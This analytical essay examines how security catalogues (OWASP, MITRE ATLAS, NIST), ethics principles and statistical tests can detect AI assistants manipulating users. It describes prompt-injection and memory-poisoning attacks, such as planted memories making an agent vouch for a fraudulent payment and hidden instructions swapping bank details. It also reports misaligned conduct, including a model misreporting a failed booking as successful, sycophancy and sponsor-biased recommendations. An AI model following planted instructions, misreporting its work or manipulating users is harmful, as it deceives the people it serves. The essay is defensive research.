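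*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) adds trust and autonomy to the triad. Trust here means justified confidence in an AI's claims, even when someone may be trying to corrupt them. To support it, a provider would record where claims come from, state how certain each one is and check them against independent sources. Autonomy means people keep their independent judgement when they use AI, and Aydin recommends pauses, confirmation steps and clear sources to preserve it.

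If integrity already covers a user's beliefs and choices, adding trust and autonomy contributes little. Trust is mostly a means of protecting integrity, and autonomy mostly repeats it. But autonomy does help describe dependence, as with the man who sends his girlfriend messages that an assistant wrote. Nobody has deceived, exhausted or manipulated him, but it is still worrying that he no longer decides what to say.

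Aydin needs autonomy as a separate aim because his versions of confidentiality, integrity and availability mainly protect the model. His "cognitive confidentiality" stops outsiders from working out how a model reasons, "cognitive integrity" stops hostile input from corrupting its reasoning, and "cognitive availability" keeps its answers good enough to use.

### How the risk scores work

Aydin's risk scores also concern the model. They cover seven weaknesses, each a way in which a prompt can lead a model astray. For each weakness he multiplies *E*, the share of attacks that succeed, by *I*, the impact of a successful attack, and by *κ* (kappa), which is meant to capture how susceptible a particular kind of model is. He then rescales the results so that the lowest of the seven becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10:

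*R* = *E* × *I* × *κ*

inherent risk = 10 × (*R* − lowest *R*) ÷ (highest *R* − lowest *R*)

Inherent risk is the risk before anyone adds a defence. The residual risk afterwards depends on *η* (eta), the proportion of successful attacks that the defence prevents:

*η* = 1 − (success rate with the defence ÷ success rate without it)

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − *η*)

If *η* is negative, the defence made matters worse.

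The numbers come from an experiment in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (Aydin, 2025), which ran 12,180 trials on seven models, including GPT-4.1-nano and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model faced neutral prompts, hostile prompts, and hostile prompts with an added instruction to think independently and verify. The instruction was adapted from Think First, Verify Always, a lesson for people. The table shows the results, with *I* equal to 1 in every row.

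| Weakness in the model | *E* | *κ* | Inherent risk | *η* | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents authoritative-looking sources | 0.931 | 1.019 | 9.33 | 0.00 | 9.34 |
| Drifts towards a bias that builds up during a conversation | 0.867 | 1.058 | 8.91 | 0.08 | 8.23 |
| Satisfies neither of two conflicting goals | 0.667 | 1.000 | 5.65 | 0.00 | 5.65 |
| Adopts a role it should refuse | 0.217 | 1.077 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
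| Repeats a false claim planted in its input | 0.559 | 1.132 | 5.21 | −0.32 | 6.87 |
| Loses the point when it has too much material | 0.933 | 1.071 | 10.00 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| Lets emotional wording override its analysis | 0.944 | 1.029 | 9.64 | 0.02 | 9.41 |

The planted false claim has a raw score *R* of 0.559 × 1 × 1.132, or 0.633. The lowest raw score in the table is 0.234 and the highest is 0.999, so the claim's inherent risk is 10 × (0.633 − 0.234) ÷ (0.999 − 0.234), or about 5.2. The defence, which told models to verify the claim, made them more likely to repeat it. Its *η* was −0.32, so the residual risk is 5.21 × 1.32, or about 6.9.

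The instruction backfired in six of the seven models. The worst affected, a Mistral model, went from repeating 30% of the planted claims to repeating 71%. A provider that added such an instruction without testing it could easily make its assistant more likely to repeat planted claims.

### Why the scores mislead

The combined scores are much less useful than the measurements behind them. Because Aydin sets impact to 1 throughout, the scores don't reflect how much harm an attack does, so an invented source in a school essay counts as much as one in a cancer patient's treatment plan. In the table, *κ* measures how much results vary across the seven models, so it can't show how susceptible any one model is. The success rates also measure different things. For invented sources, Aydin counted citations whose identifiers didn't lead to a real article, while for emotional wording he counted changes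 in the model's use of emotional words.

The rescaling causes a more serious problem. Attacks that tried to make a model adopt an improper role succeeded 21.7% of the time, yet their inherent risk score is zero because the other six weaknesses had higher raw scores. Residual risk is a multiple of inherent risk, so it would still be zero if a defence doubled the number of successful attacks. The scores also depend on which weaknesses are on the list. Without the role attacks, the planted false claim would score zero, although it works 56% of the time, and conflicting goals would fall from 5.65 to about 0.9. If every attack in the table succeeded half as often, all the inherent scores would stay the same.

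Aydin nevertheless suggests fixed thresholds. A residual risk below 5 allows standard deployment with regular monitoring, while a risk above 9 requires the provider to add further controls before deployment. He calls these thresholds illustrations, and they should remain so, because a relative score can't show whether a system is safe enough to release.

A small choice of definition can greatly change the score for invented sources. The defence has a median *η* of zero in the table but 0.58 across the individual model results in the companion paper, probably because the risk score counts only replies that contain a citation, so a model gets no credit for declining to invent one. With the higher figure, the residual risk would drop from 9.3 to about 3.9, moving it from the most restrictive band to the least.

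Even a better formula would leave the user largely unprotected. A model that resists all seven attacks has kept its own reasoning intact, but if its provider tells it to frighten travellers into buying insurance, it may do so very reliably.

### Treating the model as the threat

CogSLLaM, the framework Mator and colleagues propose, fits better because it protects the person who reads the output. Its threat model treats the language model as a possible attacker, whether or not anyone intends harm, so it can cover both a seller's instructions and misleading behavior the model learned in training.

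The system would begin with summaries of documents. It would break a summary into claims, map which claims support or contradict one another, and compare this map with one of the sources. In an invented example, a summary describes a "widespread" hacking campaign against American energy infrastructure, but the sources show only unauthorised access at two regional utilities. The system would flag the claim as an overgeneralisation. It would also look for loaded wording, such as a statement that most people in the user's position choose the premium plan, and for bold type or bullet points that make a minor detail look important. It would correct some problems automatically and point out others to the reader.

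This is still a design, and user studies are a next step. Comparing claims with sources works only if there are sources, so it wouldn't help much when an assistant praises the traveller's careful planning. Somebody must also decide which words are loaded. Automatic corrections are also a worry, because they change text before a person reads it, and a provider with something to sell could misuse them.

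### Stating integrity exactly

An exact definition of integrity seems to need a standard for what users ought to hear. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines AI security as cryptographers do, as a game against an attacker, and uses a single game to cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. The game leaves room for such a standard in φ, a test of whether a result is helpful and harmless, but people have to supply φ. Without regulation, that gives the provider unusual authority over what counts as true and ethical. If a provider trained its model to say that elephants can fly, the model would meet its objectives by saying so.

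One way round this is to compare an assistant's answers with each other instead of with the truth. Goguen and Meseguer's property of *noninterference* does this for computers that several people use. Suppose Ann must not affect what Bob sees. Take any sequence of commands *w* that the computer might receive, and let *w*′ be the same sequence without Ann's commands. Ann doesn't interfere with Bob if, for every possible *w*,

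what Bob sees after *w* = what Bob sees after *w*′.

For example, if Ann creates a file and Bob asks for it, he must get the same "no such file" reply as if she had never logged in. Barthe explains that the property can express both confidentiality and integrity, because Ann's commands can stand either for secrets that mustn't reach the public or for untrusted data that mustn't corrupt trusted data. According to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, the property gave a formal basis to military rules on levels of secrecy.

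For an assistant, we can put a hidden sponsor in Ann's place and the user in Bob's. If only the hidden sponsor changes, the recommendation should not. Let *x* be everything that ought to affect the answer, such as the traveller's question and the insurers' prices. Let *s* and *s*′ be two hidden sponsors, either of which can be "no sponsor". Then for every *x* and every recommendation *r*,

P(*r* | *x*, *s*) = P(*r* | *x*, *s*′).

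The rule compares probabilities because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. It illustrates how to define integrity precisely, but it is not an established standard.

*One Model, Two Markets* (2026) contains a related idea, "organic integrity", for systems that recommend products. Advertisers' bids enter only the part of the system that scores sponsored items, so they affect when an ad appears but not how the system scores everything else. In a test on data from Steam, a shop for computer games, giving weight to the bids lowered the accuracy of the unsponsored recommendations only from 0.1857 to 0.1853. OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers amounts to a similar rule. By contrast, a prompt in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) tells the model to connect the answer and the advertisement "very naturally". A system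 that did this without telling its users would break the rule by design.

Some users may be happy to hear from sponsors, so the rule needs an exception. Goguen and Meseguer's conditional version of noninterference allows for this. In one of their examples, a user's command has no effect on anyone until an authorized person gives him permission to use it. Similarly, a sponsor's instruction could have no effect until the user knew about it and agreed.

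Goguen and Meseguer also insist that someone has to find out what a community needs before a proof about its computer system is worth having. Here, that means deciding what belongs in *x*. The insurer's commission clearly doesn't belong there. A discount the insurer offers only through this assistant is harder to classify, because it exists for the sponsor's benefit but also saves the traveller money.

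### Looking for a hidden sponsor

Suppose a tester asks an assistant the same question about travel insurance in 2,000 separate conversations. Half contain a hidden instruction to favour one insurer, but the conversations are otherwise identical. In this invented example, the assistant recommends that insurer in 31% of replies with the instruction and 22% without it.

To see whether chance could explain the difference, the tester first combines the two groups, in which 26.5% of replies recommend the insurer. She then works out how much the difference would typically vary if the instruction had no effect:

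√(0.265 × 0.735 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0197, or about two points.

The observed difference is about 4.6 times its standard error (*z* ≈ 4.6). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about once in 200,000 tests. The tester can conclude that the assistant breaks the rule even if she doesn't know which insurer is best, but she must be able to add and remove the instruction.

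Passing the test proves much less than failing it. If the instruction raised the rate only from 22% to 24%, a test of this size would usually miss the difference. The tester would need about 7,000 replies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A provider could therefore profit from a bias too small for the test to detect reliably.

The wording of the question also affects the result. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that the most effective user prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by an average factor of 47 in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. An assistant might therefore pass when a tester asks for a comparison table but fail when a traveller asks which policy to buy. The tester should also compare what the assistant says about the insurer, because it could recommend that insurer equally often in both groups but mention the policy's exclusions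 only when nobody is paying.

*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a similar comparison in medicine, which tested 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%, even though the ad was clearly labelled.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested put the company's interests ahead of the user's in many situations. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. To measure interference, we would also need to know how often the model recommends that product without a sponsor. Still, it is hard to think of a good reason to recommend the more expensive product so often if the two are otherwise equal.

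### What the hidden-sponsor rule misses

Much manipulation has no outside sponsor. The assistant that called a café plan brilliant would have done so with or without a hidden instruction, so it would pass the test. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a pop-up that tells a user to "keep working out to make sure you're date ready". The pop-up keeps the user engaged and leads to an injury. This case also has no sponsor to remove, and the provider's interest in engagement is the same in every conversation.

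The rule also misses tactics that an assistant uses for every sponsor. For example, an assistant might tell all travellers frightening stories about foreign hospital bills and then recommend the policy that suits each of them best. Neither the stories nor the recommendation would change with the sponsor.

A tester can catch some of these cases by changing something other than the sponsor. To test for flattery, she could submit the café plan once as her own and once as a stranger's. The assistant might reasonably be gentler about her own plan, but its estimate of whether the café will make money should stay the same. The frightening stories are harder to test for, because she would want to compare the assistant with one whose provider gained nothing from selling insurance, and she probably couldn't get one.

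Default settings raise the question of what counts as a recommendation. Suppose the booking page pre-ticks one insurer's box because that insurer paid. Changing the sponsor moves the tick, so the rule forbids this default, though a tester will catch it only by checking the screen as well as the assistant's words. A page that ticks the cheapest adequate policy for everyone passes. This seems right, and the tester doesn't have to decide whether nudges are manipulation. But a page that always ticks automatic renewal also passes, even if the provider is counting on people not to notice.

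A persuasive novel tests whether the hidden-sponsor rule forbids too much. Suppose a man asks an assistant to write a novel that will make him want to call his estranged brother. The novel works through grief and suspense and offers no evidence for him to examine, so a ban on all influence that bypasses reasoning might rule it out. The hidden-sponsor rule allows it, because his request is part of *x* and no one else secretly influences the story. The rule would forbid the novel if a phone company had secretly paid for the brothers to reconcile over one of its phones, because a different sponsor would have led to a different book and the man never agreed to be persuaded about the phone.

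## Security catalogues and ethics principles applied to the same incidents

A framework makes a problem *tractable* if it helps people turn worries into tasks that a company can assign to an engineer. For example, the worry that an assistant might manipulate people could lead to the task of listing everyone who can write to the assistant's memory. Security specialists try to do this with catalogues of risks and attacks, while governments, companies and ethicists have mostly written lists of principles.

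### Manipulation in OWASP's lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security. Respan (2026), which sells tools for testing AI systems, notes that this guidance has no legal force but that auditors and corporate buyers treat it as a baseline. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a list, with more than 100 contributors, of the most critical risks for AI agents, which plan and act as well as talk.

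The entry closest to manipulation is ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes attackers who exploit people's excessive trust in an agent "through deception, emotional manipulation, or fake explainability". Fake explainability means giving a plausible but invented explanation. In the paper's example, an AI office assistant tells a finance worker that a payment is safe because the assistant has verified the company's policy requirements. A planted memory has distorted the check, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment.

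An accompanying document, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), gives two more scenarios under the heading "Human Manipulation". In one, hidden instructions make an assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. In the other, an assistant tells the user to click on a fake security update. The document recommends monitoring whether the agent keeps to its role, restricting its tools, limiting its ability to show links, and using another model to filter its replies. Engineers could start on any of these right away, but only the filter would do much about an assistant that flatters a user into renewing her subscription. Such an assistant needs no links or special tools, and may be keeping to the role its provider gave it.

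Some technical reviewers dismiss ASI09 as a matter of interface design. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI09 Explained*, a guide from a firm that sells security audits, replies that many systems rely on the user's approval as their last safeguard, so an attacker who tricks the user into approving has defeated the system's security. This is a good reply, but it protects the user's judgement only because the system depends on it. It doesn't cover the companion app keeping her talking for another hour, because she hasn't approved anything.

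Still, the catalogue entry helps the firm's audit a great deal, because it turns a vague concern about trust into five tests. The auditors list every point where the agent asks for approval, and compare the effort each approval takes with what is at stake. They check that the screen shows the actual recipient and amount, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. They also check for a limit on the number of requests, and feed in text with false urgency or claims of authority to see whether the system flags or removes it.

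Other commercial guides interpret ASI09 more broadly. Aikido includes misaligned agents as well as attackers, and PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* includes human-like cues that persuade users to reveal secrets. SecureFlag recommends avoiding persuasive or emotional language in "safety-critical flows", but few companies would put a chatbot's goodbye in that category. ASI09 also seems to have less evidence behind it than most of the list. The launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, names a real incident or exploit for six of the ten entries, but none for ASI09.

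OWASP has no settled account of agents that mislead people without an attacker. Under "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", it first describes agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". A few pages later, it attributes the same threat to attackers who exploit prompt injection or to a model's own tendency to get round constraints. The first description could include the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment that learned to tell users a failed booking had gone through. OWASP suggests defences such as checking whether a model is truthful and behaves consistently, but describes the threat as at an early stage.

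### Misinformation, and what incident counts measure

OWASP has a separate list for applications built on language models. According to Respan, that list covers a model used as a component of an application, and the agentic list applies once the model has tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. An AI companion that remembers its user could fall under both.

LLM07 in the August 2026 edition is Misinformation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes it as output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading but credible enough to influence a decision. "Incomplete" and "misleading" cover an insurance recommendation that is accurate but leaves out the exclusions.

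In one scenario from OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in the previous edition of its catalogue, a company offers a medical chatbot without making sure it is accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses in court. OWASP calls this a breakdown of safety and security and says it required no malicious attacker. So at least one prominent security body uses "security" for accidents, although Lin and colleagues would call this a safety failure.

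The 2023 edition called the same entry "Overreliance". Respan says the new name moved the focus from the user's behaviour to the model's output. This change makes it harder to blame the user and gives engineers something to check. But it also draws attention away from the relationship between user and assistant, and some manipulation works mainly through that relationship. For example, fact-checking can do little about an AI companion that says "I exist solely for you".

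Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP compared its contributors' votes with a record of real incidents for the first time in the 2026 edition. The project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Voters put prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth place to seventh.

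OWASP attributes the low count to security teams fighting prompt injection hard, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would look the same if attacks were rare or if victims didn't notice them. Victims may well not notice manipulation, since most people in the book-buying experiment couldn't tell which books the chatbot was promoting. Misinformation is easier to discover. If a lawyer cites a case that ChatGPT invented, the judge is likely to point it out. Respan adds that the record included a database of harms from AI as well as databases of software vulnerabilities, which may also have raised misinformation's ranking.

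Tuovinen and Halunen had similar difficulties in an earlier search, reported in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* In November 2023, they searched six public databases for cases in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm. They found six cases that clearly qualified, 27 that partly did and eight that might have. They suspect that some incidents went unreported, that others never reached these databases, and that their keywords missed more. Their criteria suit a study of attacks but would exclude the sycophantic GPT-4o update, however many people it harmed, because nobody exploited a weakness.

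### MITRE's and NIST's catalogues of attacks

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry on planted memories, *Memory*, gives "manipulating the user" as its example of an attacker's hidden agenda. This technique is part of a broader one, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which also covers text planted earlier in the same conversation.

Microsoft matched the companies' hidden prompts to this part of ATLAS. The match gives security teams a common name for what they have seen, so a warning from one team can help another. ATLAS has also become easier to use for setting priorities. MITRE (2026) reports that it now updates ATLAS monthly and lets users filter techniques by maturity, which separates emerging threats from established ones.

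ATLAS also has an entry for harm to users, but it is much less helpful. MITRE's *User Harm* covers financial, reputational and other harms to "individual victims of the attack". Its parent entry, MITRE's *External Harms*, concerns adversaries who abuse their access to someone else's system, which a company doesn't need to do to manipulate users through its own assistant. PromptRiskDB's *User Harm*, from a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, lists no defences, although PromptRiskDB does link one to memory poisoning. This is reasonable in a catalogue of attacks, since engineers block the route the harm takes. But anyone who knows that a user was harmed, and doesn't know the route, will get little help from it.

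The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a more academic taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2). The 2025 edition sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, which can be to disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. A planted recommendation violates integrity but, as in Aydin's risk scores, this means the integrity of the system, not the user.

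NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024), a guide to managing risk, lists over-reliance and "emotional entanglement" among the risks that arise when people interact with AI systems. NIST's taxonomy of attacks does not cover these risks. A security team that works only from the taxonomy would therefore miss the companion app's problem, though colleagues in the same company might have it on their own list.

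### What the principle documents offer

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics principles in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) and grouped the contents under eleven values. Tuovinen and Halunen list these by frequency, with transparency first and freedom and autonomy, the value most relevant to manipulation, seventh. Security isn't one of the eleven because it usually appears in the documents as a requirement of other values, such as privacy and the avoidance of harm. Jobin and colleagues also found that documents often used the same words with different meanings and different guidance on how to put them into practice.

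The European Commission's expert group addressed manipulation more directly than most in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), which say that AI systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". The word "unjustifiably" leaves open when manipulation might be acceptable. In 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a checklist for developers, with questions about whether a system risks creating attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour or manipulating its users, and what the developer has done about each risk. These questions fit the companion apps better than anything in the attack catalogues.

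The intergovernmental texts are more general. The OECD's 2019 principles include autonomy among the values that people who build and run AI should respect. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation says governments should make the public more aware of the tendency to treat AI systems as human. Both texts address governments as well as companies, which helps explain why they offer little help to an engineer deciding what to test before a release.

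AI laboratories have since written documents describing how their models should behave, and they also use these documents in training. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It retired much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. Security catalogues have developed in almost the opposite way, adding more specific techniques, identifiers and defences.

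Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also relies mainly on judgement, but it is quite specific about manipulation. Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should treat this as a warning sign. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not use it to manipulate users against the users' own interests, for example through false urgency. That rule covers a case that the attack catalogues leave out, in which Anthropic's paying customer wants to manipulate the user. It protects users much less if Anthropic itself wants to manipulate them, since Anthropic can rewrite the constitution. A model also may not behave as the constitution describes, and only testing can establish whether it does.

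### Do principles settle anything?

Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that AI ethics had copied its approach from medicine without the conditions that make it work there. Doctors and patients broadly share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put it first. Medicine also has a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and penalties for those who ignore them. Mittelstadt thought AI development lacked all of these. For example, a surgeon can lose her licence for pressuring a patient into an unnecessary operation, but designers don't need a licence, so they can't lose one for writing a chatbot goodbye that pressures users to stay.

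He also suspected that the agreement on principles was partly an illusion. Everyone can endorse "respect for autonomy" as long as nobody has to say what it rules out. A companion app's makers might claim that they respect users' autonomy by giving them the affectionate character they chose. A critic would reply that the character makes it harder for users to leave. Both sides can appeal to the principle, but it doesn't settle their disagreement.

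*From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2020) accepts much of this criticism and tries to supply the missing methods by collecting tools that developers could use to apply each principle. It found many tools for explaining a model's decisions but fewer for some other principles, and many of the tools were hard to use. This suggests that the principles can be useful to engineers, but only after somebody does a good deal of further work on each one.

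Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) defends principles on different grounds. She concedes that general principles are a poor starting point for writing exact rules, but thinks they matter mainly for their influence on the field's culture. An engineer who has absorbed the principle of respecting users' autonomy may object to the clingy goodbye at a design meeting, before anyone has classified it. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and it depends on managers who will listen.

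The GPT-4o update supports Mittelstadt more than it supports his critics. OpenAI already had a published principle against sycophancy, and testers had doubts about the update, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy.

His argument also applies to security catalogues. OWASP can supply methods, but it can't make a company share its users' aims, and it can't punish a company that ignores its list. A company that profits when its chatbot pressures departing users to stay has no more reason to adopt ASI09 than to adopt a principle of autonomy.

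### Three incidents under both kinds of framework

The table compares the frameworks by showing the most relevant next step under each for three incidents described earlier. Companies hid prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and companion apps pleaded with users who were trying to leave.

| Framework | Poisoned recommendations | Sycophantic update | Pleading companion |
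|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list | Check what enters the assistant's memory | No clear entry | Flag emotional pressure, if ASI09 applies without an outside attacker |
| OWASP's language-model list | Limit what the model can do if someone fools it | Check claims against reliable sources, which misses empty praise | No entry |
| MITRE ATLAS | Protect the memory from planted text | No entry | No entry |
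| NIST AI 100-2 | Filter outside text and separate it from instructions | No entry | No entry |
| EU guidelines and checklist | Respect users' autonomy, with no step for finding planted text | Guard against over-reliance | Assess attachment, addiction and manipulation, then reduce them |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents | Train the model to treat outside text as information | Train the model to assess things honestly | Train the model not to exploit emotions, in the company's own models only |

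Security catalogues are better for the poisoned recommendations. They identify the route, name the technique and suggest where to put a defence, whereas "respect autonomy" wouldn't lead anyone to inspect a prefilled message box. The principle is still useful for explaining to a marketing department why the hidden prompt is wrong. All four security rows would be much less useful if the provider had written the prompt itself.

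No single entry fits the sycophantic update well. The thumbs-up ratings were genuine, so the data and model poisoning entry in OWASP's language-model list is a poor match. It would have fitted well if a rival had organised thousands of dishonest ratings. The misinformation entry fits the assistant's claim that a café plan will make money, but not praise that makes no factual claim. Checking that profit claim against reliable sources won't help much when the user supplied most of the facts. The EU checklist's question about over-reliance is relevant but wouldn't have revealed that the new training signal rewarded flattery. OpenAI's remedy, a sycophancy test that can block a release, is more practical than the next step under any of the six.

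The ethics principles handle the companion app better than the other incidents, because they cover manipulation even if no outsider attacked the app and its provider approved every line. But a developer can answer the checklist's question about manipulation by writing that it has "taken appropriate measures", and the question provides no way to tell whether that answer is empty. An audit like the one by De Freitas and colleagues would give the developer a number to report, but running one takes a security tester's habits as well as a concern about manipulation.

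Some of the gaps come from sorting incidents by technique or by value, when it would be more useful to sort them by how the harm came about. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, distinguishes three intentional mechanisms (harm by design, misuse of AI and attacks on AI systems) from three unintentional ones (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from the way an AI system is integrated). The poisoned recommendations are attacks on an AI system, and the sycophantic update is an AI failure. The companion's pleading is harm by design if the company intended it, and an AI failure if not. The scheme therefore covers each incident and shows what an investigator needs to find out.

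The two approaches can also lead to different judgments about who is in the wrong. Tuovinen and Halunen note that organisations traditionally think of security as protection for their own assets, while ethics documents treat security as something organisations owe to the people their systems affect. People have worn spectacle frames designed to confuse facial recognition, and artists can use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures so that they spoil the training of image generators. Whoever runs the system sees these as attacks, while the people using them see them as ways to protect their privacy or their work.

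Assistants raise the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine defines prompt injection as input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. Taken literally, this definition classes a traveller as an attacker for requesting a comparison table to get around the sponsor's promotion. A provider's security team could then end up defending the sponsor from the traveller. To avoid this, the team has to decide whose interests it is protecting before it uses the security catalogue, and the ethics principles are better suited to that decision.

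### What happened when engineers did this for privacy

Engineers have already turned one ethical principle, privacy, into a catalogue of threats. In 2011, Mina Deng, Kim Wuyts and colleagues published LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy problems in a system's design. They modelled it on STRIDE, Microsoft's method for finding security threats. LINDDUN is an acronym for seven threat types, which the current version words slightly differently from the original. The examples below use an imaginary clinic's booking app.

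| Threat type | What goes wrong | In the clinic's app |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Someone connects separate pieces of data about a person | An analyst connects two bookings made from the same phone |
| Identifying | Someone works out who the person is | A postcode and a birthday give away an "anonymous" patient |
| Non-repudiation | The person can't deny having done something | A signed log proves that she asked about a pregnancy test |
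| Detecting | Someone learns that data exist without reading them | "This email is already registered" reveals that she is a patient |
| Data disclosure | The system collects, keeps or shares too much | The app asks for her employer's name to book a check-up |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | She doesn't know what happens to her data or can't change it | She can't find out who has seen her bookings |
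| Non-compliance | The system breaks a law, policy or standard | The clinic keeps her records for longer than the law allows |

To use the method, a team draws a diagram of a system's people, processes, data stores and data flows. It then considers which of the seven threats could arise at each point, using further diagrams that break each threat into more specific causes. Finally, it ranks the threats and chooses a defence for each. This turns the principle "respect patients' privacy" into a list of places to look and questions to answer, so two teams that examine the same app have a fair chance of finding similar problems.

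LINDDUN also avoids the main weakness of the attack catalogues, because it recognises that the organisation running the system can itself be the source of a threat. A clinic that collects too much data has a privacy problem even if nobody breaks in. LINDDUN's priorities also differ from those of security. STRIDE treats being able to deny an action as a threat because it makes fraud hard to prove, while LINDDUN treats being unable to deny one as a threat because the proof may expose the person who did it. A catalogue of manipulation could likewise include the provider as a possible source of threats and put the user's interests first, even where they conflict with the provider's idea of security.

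But LINDDUN leaves out quite a lot of the principle. It follows data, so it finds problems that show up as data in the wrong place. Helen Nissenbaum, who later wrote about manipulation with Susser and Roessler, argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting where people gave it. The team's diagram can show that a clinic sends bookings to a life insurer, but somebody still has to recognise this as a betrayal of the patient. Much of that judgement ends up in LINDDUN's non-compliance category, where teams may be tempted to ask the legal department only whether a practice is lawful.

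The legal scholar Daniel Solove's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) lists sixteen kinds of privacy problem. Two of them, intrusion and "decisional interference", concern a person's life and choices more than her data. Decisional interference is the closest to manipulation, although Solove had mainly governments in mind when he described it. It would therefore have been the most useful part of privacy here, but the seven types don't really cover it either.

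Later researchers have tried to put people back into threat modelling. *Human HARMS*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of security researchers at Cambridge University, describes a method for finding ways that people could use a device against each other. In its example, an abusive partner could use a smart speaker in a shared home to read out distressing messages, set alarms for the middle of the night, or move appointments in a shared calendar until the victim doubts her own memory. The partner may be authorised to use the speaker, so a team that looked only for unauthorised access would miss this abuse. The team can still redesign the device, for example so that it notifies everyone in the household who changed an appointment.

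A similar method for manipulation could trace messages the way LINDDUN traces data. A team would diagram everything that can shape what an assistant tells its user, including training, standing instructions, memory, outside text and screen layout. At each point, the team would ask whether anyone, including the provider, could introduce a false claim, a hidden sponsor, an invented deadline, undeserved praise or an appeal to guilt. Most causes of the three incidents would appear on the diagram, and the team could write a test for each.

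The method would probably miss the man who has an assistant write all his messages to his girlfriend, because each message may be fine on its own. It also wouldn't show whether an affectionate AI companion is helping a widower through a bad winter or replacing the friends he might have made. A team could keep one open question at the end of its list for such cases, such as whether users would object if they saw everything the assistant had done to influence them. Two teams might well answer it differently, and judging by LINDDUN's history, they would be tempted to drop it for that reason.

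## Testing whether a system manipulates

A test for manipulation needs a behaviour to look for, a way to provoke it, a way to detect it and a pass mark. For the travel-insurance assistant, the behaviour could be inventing a deadline. A tester could try to provoke it by hiding a sponsor's instruction in the assistant's prompt and asking about insurance 1,000 times. A short program could then compare every deadline the assistant mentions with the insurer's price list, and the pass mark could be zero false deadlines.

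Flattery is much harder to test for. People disagree about how much praise is too much, and praise for a café plan can't be checked against a price list. If the test counted any praise as a failure, the assistant could never congratulate anyone.

The easiest rules to test are narrow ones with a factual answer. In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, announced a benchmark called RealityTest, a fixed set of test cases for comparing models. It checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. The responses are fairly easy to judge, since a system that claims to be human is wrong whatever its tone.

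### What security and ethics practice supply

Security teams already use red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. A red team reports an attack success rate, the share of its attempts that worked. After engineers fix a weakness, the team repeats the attacks to see whether the fix holds.

A red team can also measure how long an attack takes to develop. A UK government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports how long the institute's red team took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The team could still get round some of the safeguards on every system it tested.

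In a jailbreak, a user tries to get something forbidden from the system. To test for manipulation, a red team has to play other roles, such as a seller who plants instructions or a sales manager who rewrites the assistant's prompt. It should also play a lonely user who says goodnight to a companion app, and check how the app replies. A team that thinks only about attackers may leave out this test because the user isn't attacking anything.

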